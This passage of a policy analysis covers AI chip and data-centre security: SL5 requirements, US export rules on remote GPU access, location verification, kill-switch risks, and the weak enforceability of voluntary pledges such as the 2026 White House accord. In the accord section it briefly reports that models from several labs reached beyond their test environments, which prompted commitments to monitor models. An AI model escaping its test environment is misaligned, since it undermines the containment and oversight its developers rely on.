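None of these texts binds hardware makers by its own terms or names a buyer that requires compliance. EN 304 223 has the highest formal standing of the European texts, since national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. But it isn't a harmonised standard. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for it. Following EN 304 223 therefore gives a company no legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act or any other EU law.

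The Pentagon seems the buyer most likely to change this with its planned security framework for AI. Government contractors know the SP 800-53 catalogue well, so an overlay on it would be easy to adopt.

### Are the strictest levels worth it?

SL5 would be expensive, though Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost. Part of the cost to each customer depends on how many customers share it. Suppose a chip designer spends $200 million to add memory isolation. If five AI developers split the cost, each pays $40 million. If the designer instead adds the feature to all of the million chips it sells, the price of each rises by $200, including for customers that no spy agency will target. The cost of special buildings and racks, by contrast, grows with the number of machines inside.

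The task force's main reply is that SL5 would apply only to models that pass a capability threshold, and that for now it wants to preserve the option of reaching that level. This answers the charge that it wants to fortify every data centre. But preserving that option in a building or a chip still costs money, and the draft lets each company set its own threshold. A developer that found SL5 too expensive could decide that none of its models had reached the threshold.

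A stronger argument for the expense is that the developer would not bear all the harm from a theft. RAND's 2024 report gives national security, as well as commercial value, as a reason for protecting models. On Anderson's reasoning about who bears the loss, this supports public funding or a legal duty, at least for the most dangerous models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include work on hardware. Imposing such costs on the health insurer makes little sense, because its model would be of limited use to a foreign state.

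AI developers may worry more about slower work than about the cost. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. All outside data would first have to go through screening in a separate area, even though the task force admits that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious training data.

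Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by letting most experiments run outside the enclaves, where researchers can test new code quickly. They treat training across several sites as an open question and say new evidence could change the requirements. This is reasonable for a first draft, but it gives chip and construction firms a weak basis for orders they must start on years in advance.

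The isolation may also be less complete than it sounds. One expert told RAND that classified networks with no intended link to the internet still had about 300 unintended communications a year. RAND also cites research that found 17 malware families over 15 years that used USB devices to cross air gaps. Moving model weights between buildings on physical media would create more opportunities for such malware. SL5 adds other barriers for that reason, but a buyer should not treat disconnection as proof of safety.

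The SL5 label would not prove much by itself either. Government facilities of this type need official accreditation, but the draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its building. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether this provides meaningful assurance. Such approval is an even weaker check than the vendor-paid evaluations that Anderson criticised, because it need not involve anyone outside the company.

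The shortage of suppliers is the hardest objection to answer. The draft requires operators to use network encryption devices from two different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose everything. It calls for several suppliers of other critical components only "where feasible", and this is least feasible for AI chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends that the US government discourage data centres from buying Chinese components. That might remove some compromised parts, but it would also leave even fewer companies to buy from.

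The task force says chip providers took part in its work, although its unfinished list of contributors includes nobody from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, can add the features itself. Other developers will need to make the same demands together, early enough to influence a design. Microsoft and Google reportedly planned to do this by making Caliptra a condition of purchase, but Caliptra is a small part with a free design. Memory isolation would require changes to the main chip, and Nvidia has less reason to make them while customers are competing for every chip it can supply.

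## Checking who uses AI chips and where

Nvidia has more reason to cooperate with the US government, which can block its exports, than with a few cautious AI developers. But the government mainly wants chip makers and cloud providers to find out who is using AI chips and turn some of those users away, rather than to protect customers better.

A cloud provider has a duty to its tenants to keep them isolated from one another. It may also have to refuse a tenant because of who owns it, which is a duty to a state, and tenants cannot enforce that duty or release the provider from it. The two duties can also conflict, because a provider protects a tenant best by seeing as little of its work as possible, but must learn something about that work to enforce a rule about it.

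### The American rule on remote access

For years, the United States restricted sales of its most powerful chips without restricting rentals. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. This includes their subsidiaries in other countries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). The same companies could legally rent those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

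A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau decides each application case by case. The rule is "interim final", meaning that it took effect before the public could comment.

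"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is

TPP = R × b

where R is its top speed in trillions of operations a second and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight each. If a Chinese group owned the health insurer, the single server that runs its app would use about 1% of the allowance.

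Linked data centres count as one if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a neocloud rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at one site and 400 at another. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but together they do, with 12.7 million TPP. The neocloud needs a licence if it runs the sites as one system but apparently not if it keeps them separate, so it has an obvious way to avoid the rule.

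The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", but in practice it leaves out those in the United States, because the licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, not sales between American companies for use at home. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that American data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to US chips. Most of that is ByteDance renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, though the estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000. Even the lowest figure is far above the threshold that applies abroad. One possible reason Chinese companies do not rent more in America is that US intelligence agencies can watch them more easily there.

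The second part of the rule depends on where chips go, regardless of who will use them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. One of the researchers behind the ByteDance estimate told Rogelberg that smugglers will probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

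| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Both licence requirements take effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day grace period ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served the listed companies must have a licence to continue |

The rule's first requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is, and the 90 days are for services that were already running. News reports differ on these points. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the requirement as covering data centres in the embargoed countries and says the 90 days are for companies with pending chip sales. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show online shoppers.

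A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat matters much more to a neocloud that wants next year's chips than to one that has finished buying. The wording may be mild because of doubts about the rule's legal basis, since BIS had said for 17 years that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past deployments "contestable". Nvidia supports the rule but wants Congress to authorise it in legislation. A suitable bill, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House of Representatives by May 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that industry groups and foreign governments were resisting it.

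### What suppliers must find out

US export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and an official can infer knowledge from a company's decision not to look. A supplier can therefore be found to have knowledge even if its customer never mentioned China. The rule requires "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. The table sets out what this means in practice.

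| Question | Chip seller | Cloud provider outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| Who ultimately owns the customer? | Check the buyer | Check the tenants |
| Who will use the chips over a network? | Ask about the buyer's plans and look for signs that they are false | Identify the tenants, and the customers of any tenant that resells computing |
| How much will the listed companies use? | Estimate before the sale | Keep a running total across linked sites |
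| What will they use it for? | Ask, if relying on the recommender exemption | Ask, and find some way to verify the answer |

The cloud provider has the harder task because its customers keep changing. A data centre operator that buys chips for European tenants and later signs up a large Chinese tenant needs a licence at that point, even though the original sale was lawful.

Resellers make it even harder to check who uses the chips. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud rents 1,000 H100s to a start-up in Singapore, which rents 900 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The rule covers indirect access, and 900 H100s exceed the threshold, but the neocloud deals only with the start-up. The neocloud needs a contract that requires the start-up to name its customers, much as a server maker needs one that requires its firmware supplier to provide fixes.

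The chip maker is even further from the company in Shenzhen. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, most of the duty to check users should fall on the neocloud, which can see who logs in and who pays. But American courts can reach Nvidia and may not be able to reach the neocloud, which is a good reason to put a duty on the chip maker as well, even if it checks users less efficiently.

Some exporters already had to do such checks. In January 2026, BIS set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the exporter must supply a list of remote users with ties to eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

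The penalties under US export law are heavier than anything in a standard cloud contract. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a company that sells $30 million of GPUs without a required licence could be fined $60 million. Wilful violators can go to prison. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, notes in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that exporters must already trace users down the supply chain, but that gaps in enforcement remain. It wants stricter checks on intermediaries.

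### How a chip can show where it is

Paperwork can show only where a buyer promised to put a chip. In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service for data centre owners that can show where the chip actually is. The owner installs a small program on its servers that reports each GPU's power use, workload, temperature and faults to a dashboard, mainly to help the owner run its machines efficiently. The program also lets the owner prove each GPU's identity and location to US export officials.

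Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia would estimate location from the time a GPU's replies take to reach Nvidia's own servers. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne had set out the principle in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number to sign with its private key, as in attestation, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip cannot be further away than

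d = v × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and v is the signal's speed, about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there.

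A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one. However, a chip in its declared location may look too far away if its connection is slow. The method is also too imprecise to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia. And it assumes that the key is still inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. TEE.fail exploited the same weakness in server processors.

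On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The service then covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. The requirement matters because a smuggler would never volunteer for such a check. If a neocloud buys 1,000 GPUs and only 700 report, Nvidia knows to ask about the other 300. It can also send someone to look, since it already inspects some customers' sites after delivery.

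The announcement came two weeks after the remote access rule, but a location check does little to enforce the first part of that rule. A GPU in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant would pass the check, because it is where its owner said it would be. Fleet Intelligence can help catch a neocloud that ships chips to China, but identifying a tenant in China still requires checking passports, company registers and bank details.

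### Proposals that would go further

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposes that cloud providers check customers roughly as banks do. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary customers. Above it, providers would verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk cases. Egan and Heim argue that this is more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip.

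The November rule adopts part of this idea, but for a narrower purpose. It targets companies from particular countries, while Egan and Heim also wanted governments to notice sudden advances in AI by anyone.

Heim and seven colleagues gave cloud providers a larger part in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Only the first of these four roles is a duty to the customer. To verify a customer's activity without reading its data, a provider could use information that it mostly has already, such as the number of chips, the hours on the bill and the pattern of network traffic. The total number of operations is

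C = n × p × u × t

where n is the number of chips, p the top speed of each, u the share of that speed the customer actually achieves and t the time in seconds. For 760 H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed for 90 days, C is about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

A 2023 Biden administration order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs that reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company just under the November rule's threshold would need more than ten years to reach that total. It could get there in 90 days by using 43 unconnected providers at once, if its engineers could split the training among them, and each provider would see only its own share. Heim and colleagues stress international cooperation partly because of problems like this.

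The recommender exemption is also hard to check with this method. Traffic patterns and hours of use can help distinguish training a large model from answering users' queries. They are less likely to show whether those queries come from a shopping site or a chatbot, particularly if the customer wants to hide it. Confidential computing, which the health insurer needs to protect its patients' data, prevents the provider from inspecting the workload directly.

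The most ambitious proposal would put enforcement in the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie and colleagues describe an extra processor that sits beside the AI chip and monitors it. A sealed enclosure protects both from tampering. The processor could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size, or stop the run if it did not, without revealing the model. All sides could inspect the software, and updates could change the rules. The design is intended for rival countries that would not accept each other's word or let each other's inspectors read their models.

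| Measure | Who would do the work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on large customers | Cloud providers | Banks have done similar checks for decades, and the November rule requires a version |
| Estimates of a customer's total computing | Cloud providers | Feasible from billing records, for one provider at a time |
| Verifying the kind of work | Cloud providers | Partly feasible, but untested against customers who disguise it |
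| Location checks | Chip makers and data centre operators | In use on over 100,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Chips that enforce rules | Chip designers | A research design that needs new hardware and a reliable tamper-proof enclosure |

The enclosure is a serious obstacle. AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees for server processors, and the attacker here could be a government with unlimited time and the chip in its own laboratory.

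### An off switch that an attacker could seize

A mechanism that can disable a chip is useful for enforcing rules, but dangerous if the wrong person controls it. Such mechanisms became the subject of an international dispute in 2025. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

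Nvidia denied it. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, addressed as much to Washington as to Beijing. Reber argued that any built-in means of disabling a chip is a single point of failure that hackers will eventually find, and that no backdoor can be limited to people with good intentions. Reber added that people accept remote locking on their phones because they can choose whether to use it.

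Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and for which it would have kept copies of the keys. The example is weaker than it looks, because it is better evidence that such controls fail than that attackers take them over. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, came from a 16-bit checksum. A user could forge the data that gave the government access by trying up to 65,536 possibilities. This let users escape the government's control, but it did not let outsiders gain that control.

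An attacker could still capture the shutdown mechanism. Suppose a government could switch off 100,000 GPUs with one signed command, and a thief stole the signing key. If the thief shut the GPUs down for a day, $6 million of computing time would be lost, at $2.50 per GPU per hour, and the insurer's app would stop answering patients.

Designers could require several keys to operate the off switch. Suppose each key has a one in 50 chance of being stolen in a given year, and each theft is independent. Requiring any three of five keys, instead of a single key, would cut the yearly chance of thieves gaining control of the switch to about one in 13,000. But if the switch had a flaw like the one in AMI's controller firmware, which let attackers in without a password, they would be able to operate it without any of the keys.

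Advocates of location checks reply that these objections don't apply to such checks. When a chip signs a random number, whoever sent the number can estimate roughly where the chip is, and the chip need not accept any command to stop. An attacker who took over the system could learn where data centres are, which would be valuable to a spy, but could not use it to turn anything off. Nvidia evidently accepts the distinction, because it presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool that reads data from GPUs and cannot change their settings, and repeated that its chips have no kill switch.

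Reber's argument against off switches is sound, but data centres already have remote controls. A management controller can switch off a server, and whoever holds a chip maker's signing key could issue firmware that stops a chip from working. The machine's owner, however, normally controls the management controller and can decline to install the firmware. The owner could neither control nor refuse a mandatory switch held by a government.

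Fleet Intelligence deserves more scrutiny now that some neoclouds have to use it. It puts another program from the same supplier on all their servers, and Nvidia's earlier program for relaying GPU health readings had a flaw that let strangers crash it. A neocloud should ask for the right to inspect the program, to run it with as few privileges as possible and to know who can see the location records. Foreign buyers may worry that Nvidia could later add an off switch through an update, and a contract limiting what the program may do would reassure them more than a blog post would.

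## Public pledges by hardware and cloud companies

Nvidia's assurance that its chips have no kill switch is a voluntary commitment. Infrastructure vendors have made many such promises about security, some alone and some jointly at a government's request. A few are specific, but others commit the vendor to almost nothing.

### Four questions to ask of a promise

A customer deciding whether to rely on a promise can ask whether it specifies an action, a deadline, evidence that outsiders can check, and a consequence for failure. A server maker could include all four by promising to release repaired firmware within 30 days of receiving the repair from its supplier, publish both dates for every flaw, and refund 5% of the price of any server it repaired late. HPE and Lenovo would have met that deadline in March 2025, when they released AMI's controller fix on the first day. A promise to "take firmware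 security seriously" includes none of the four, so nobody could show that a company had broken it.

Evidence is the most important of the four. If outsiders can see a failure, buyers can go elsewhere and the FTC may treat the promise as deceptive, even if the company named no penalty. A penalty does little if nobody can tell when the company owes it. Apple's public log of its server software is a good example of evidence a company supplied without a regulator asking.

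### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The text is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

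*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will stop them from breaking into other computer systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that any problems are addressed. The clause about break-ins followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

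The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced five. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table below adds what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
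| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether the company says it took place |

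The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, and those standards are internal. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report in 2029 and still meet every deadline. The findings go to the company's own board, and none of the deadlines requires the company to publish them. Ross Anderson's concern about vendors choosing lenient evaluators also applies here. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

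The accord also lacks penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but New Vision reports that it has no mechanism for holding companies liable, and quotes the French lawyer Eric Barbry asking who would punish a company that failed to comply. The task force that oversees the accord comes closest to enforcing it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

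The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor would risk an FTC case for deception, but one that failed to hold a meeting it had "aimed" to hold would probably not have deceived anyone.

### What the accord asks of a chip maker

The accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Nvidia trains its own models, including the Nemotron family, but whether these count as frontier models is debatable. None of the four commitments mentions GPUs, drivers or firmware. Nvidia could hire an auditor, convene its board and still leave a flaw like the one in its Container Toolkit unrepaired for a year without breaking the accord.

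In the text quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the signatories say they believe that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". This wording is broad enough to cover chips, but a statement of belief does not commit Nvidia to any particular repair or test.

The accord might still affect chip makers and cloud providers through their customers. If an intruder altered a model's weights in memory, a developer that monitors its models in use might notice that the model's outputs had changed. A thorough auditor could then ask whether the server's memory protections were on. The developer would have to get that information from its cloud provider, but the accord gives the developer no right to it.

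Google is the only one of the three largest cloud providers that signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The guest list in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) also included the heads of AMD, Broadcom and the memory-chip maker Micron. None of those companies signed, nor did Intel, Dell, Supermicro, Oracle or CoreWeave.

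The text had little for AMD or Dell to commit to, because their main business is not building frontier models. That reason does not apply to Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped shape the text before the lunch, according to people who spoke to Politico. Nvidia therefore could have proposed duties for chip makers, but the final text contains none.

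### Earlier pledges and what became of them

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

The most relevant of these commitments was to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. It set no minimum level of protection, so a company could claim to have kept it after spending almost any amount. It also covered only each company's own models, so Amazon's signature made no promise about the weights that its cloud customers keep on its servers.

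Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, making part of the voluntary arrangement mandatory. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026), less than 15 months after it was issued, and the AGORA database of AI policies lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). The companies' promises did not depend on the order, but the administration that had asked for them had left office.

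The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how it would judge whether a model posed severe risks and what it would do if the risks were too high. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Samsung were among the first signatories, and Nvidia was one of four companies that joined later. The commitments also included the 2023 promise about protecting weights.

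In 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks. The list included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not IBM or Samsung. Anyone could make this comparison, because the deadline and the documents were public.

A company can publish a framework without following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The dispute embarrassed the company, but the Seoul text sets no other consequence for a breach.

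The Secure by Design pledge is the closest of the four to what a cloud customer needs. CISA launched it in May 2024 with 68 software companies, and more than 300 eventually signed. AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, HPE and Lenovo were among the first. Signatories had one year to show progress on seven goals:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
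- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- more customers installing security updates
- a published policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws
- complete and timely public records of flaws
- better means for customers to find evidence of a break-in

These goals would help the health insurer, whose model is less capable than those the White House and Seoul pledges cover. But Secure by Design applies to business software and cloud services, not physical products, so it is unclear whether it covers firmware. HPE could regard the code in a management controller as software it supplies or as part of a server, which the pledge excludes.

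CISA could not penalise a company for missing the goals. In the pledge, it encouraged companies to publish their progress and asked those that fell short to tell it what they had done and why. In April 2025, two of the officials who led the programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced they were leaving CISA, weeks before the first signatories' year ended.

The table applies the four questions to each pledge, with separate rows for the accord as signed and for its later deadlines.

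| Pledge | Act | Date | Evidence outsiders can check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No |
| The accord's deadlines, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Little beyond the roadmap | No |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | No | Partly, since some call for public reports | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Yes, for publishing a framework | Yes for publication, much less for following it | No |
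| Secure by Design, 2024 | Yes | Yes, a year after signing | Partly, since companies mostly choose how to show progress | No |

### Do companies keep their promises?

The most detailed study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they had met the eight commitments. The average score was about 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%.

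The companies scored much lower on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so even the companies that disclosed something disclosed, on average, only about half of what the researchers were looking for.

These scores measure only what companies disclose. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may still protect its weights well. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some defences secret, because a detailed description could help a thief. The method can also be too generous, since a company can earn points for describing a practice its staff ignore.

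Secrecy is still a weak justification for a score of zero. A company could, for example, announce that an independent tester had assessed its defences against RAND's SL3, without revealing how those defences work. Cloud providers already do something similar when they publish a security certificate but keep the detailed audit report confidential.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments take better account of the AI supply chain. This matters particularly for Nvidia, whose score on weight protection covers its own models but not the memory protections in the GPUs that hold other companies' models.

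Two newer assessments do not fill this gap, because neither covered the security of chips and servers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed both the questions and the companies. IBM scored 95, so a large vendor can evidently disclose a great deal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight developers in December 2025 and gave none higher than a C+. It graded Google but not Nvidia, Amazon or Microsoft.

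Evidence on the Secure by Design pledge comes mostly from the companies themselves, though customers can verify some of it. In 2024, for example, AWS began to require multi-factor authentication for the most powerful type of customer account, and customers could confirm this by trying to log in without it. But AWS had announced this plan in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed, so the pledge cannot have been the reason for the original decision. It may have encouraged AWS to go further.

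The White House accord could also leave security much as it was, even if every signatory complies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the signatories were already taking some of the promised measures or had previously committed to them. A better test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, before and after the accord. Amazon and Microsoft could serve as the comparison for Google if all three published enough information.

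### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

Supporters of pledges can point to promises that later became legal duties. Biden's order followed the first 2023 commitments by about 100 days. The Seoul promise has a closer legal counterpart in California's SB 53, a September 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. The frameworks must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Legislators can more easily require something that companies already do, and the companies can't as readily call it impossible.

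The White House accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Barbry has doubts about enforcement, but he told AFP that companies cannot simply ignore voluntary codes when calls for regulation are growing.

The argument that pledges delay legislation is based largely on timing. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States did not join them, and eight days later it had a voluntary accord instead. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. Isenstadt and Curi report that the administration wanted to rely on the industry's expertise. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

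The accord may not have delayed anything, since the administration opposed new restrictions anyway. The 2023 commitments also do not show that pledges produce lasting laws, because Biden might have issued the order without them and Trump was able to revoke it in a day. A pledge probably helps legislators most when it is as specific as the Seoul promise to publish a framework, because they can copy the requirement and add a penalty.

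The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, 20 months before CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge. The two cover many of the same topics, including security updates and the disclosure of flaws, but the Act also applies to physical products and carries fines.

The White House accord is a much weaker basis for legislation, at least for hardware. If Congress enacted it word for word, Nvidia might have to pay for audits of its language models but would have no new duty to fix its GPU drivers.

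## Why companies join standards efforts

Suppliers help write ordinary security standards as well as public pledges, and customers, auditors and courts may later judge them by those standards. Taking part costs money, and complying with the finished standard can cost more. Companies have several possible reasons to take part anyway, only some of which also lead them to follow the standard.

### Eight motives

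| Motive | What a company with this motive is likely to do |
|---|---|
| Making products work together | Adopt the standard quickly and press others to adopt it |
| Sharing costs | Contribute code or tests, then stop maintaining its own version |
| Learning early | Send engineers to meetings but propose little text |
| Steering the text towards its own technology | Propose text that matches products it already sells |
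| Gaining a presumption of conformity | Concentrate on standards linked to a law, and want them finished before the law applies |
| Signalling quality | Favour a public test that careless rivals would fail |
| Limiting liability | Favour precise lists of tasks, with many of them assigned to customers |
| Forestalling stricter law | Join when legislation threatens, and resist audits and penalties |

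Compatibility is a company's strongest reason to follow a standard it helped write. A GPU that does not support SPDM, the common method chips in a server use to check one another, is harder to sell to companies that build servers from several makers' parts. This pressure does not apply to many security features, because a product can omit them and remain compatible. For example, a GPU that fails to clear its memory between tenants still works with every other part of the server.

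Following a harmonised standard also gives a company a legal benefit, the presumption of conformity. A processor maker that hopes to avoid an outside assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act would want the standard to be ready before December 2027 and to require roughly what its chips already do.

Signalling works only if the signal costs careful suppliers less than careless ones. Ross Anderson borrowed George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, where the owner of a good car could stand out by offering a warranty that would cost the owner of a bad car much more. A certificate can do the same for server firmware if bad firmware fails the test. A membership logo doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because both pay the same dues.

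A company that fears lawsuits can benefit from a standard by complying with it, which makes the company's products safer and provides evidence of reasonable care. It can also benefit without making its products safer, by getting difficult tasks assigned to someone else in the standard.

Any of these motives could lead a company to join, so a buyer can infer little about the company's motive from its membership. The buyer can learn more from what the company does afterwards, especially whether it adopts the resulting standard and lets outsiders check.

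### Joining without adopting, and waiting for others

Suppose a server maker spends $200,000 a year, including an engineer's time, on membership of a standards group. It gains $500,000 a year because it hears early what buyers will want and its sales staff can use the group's logo. Following the group's firmware standard would cost another $3m a year and bring in $2m of extra profit from security-conscious customers.

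| Choice | Yearly gain | Yearly cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out and do not adopt | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Join but do not adopt | $0.5m | $0.2m | +$0.3m |
| Join and adopt | $2.5m | $3.2m | −$0.7m |
| Stay out and adopt | $2m | $3m | −$1m |

The server maker does best by joining the standards effort but not adopting the standard, unless an existing customer makes the standard a condition of purchase and that customer's orders bring in more than $1m of profit a year. Losing those orders would then cost more than adopting the standard.

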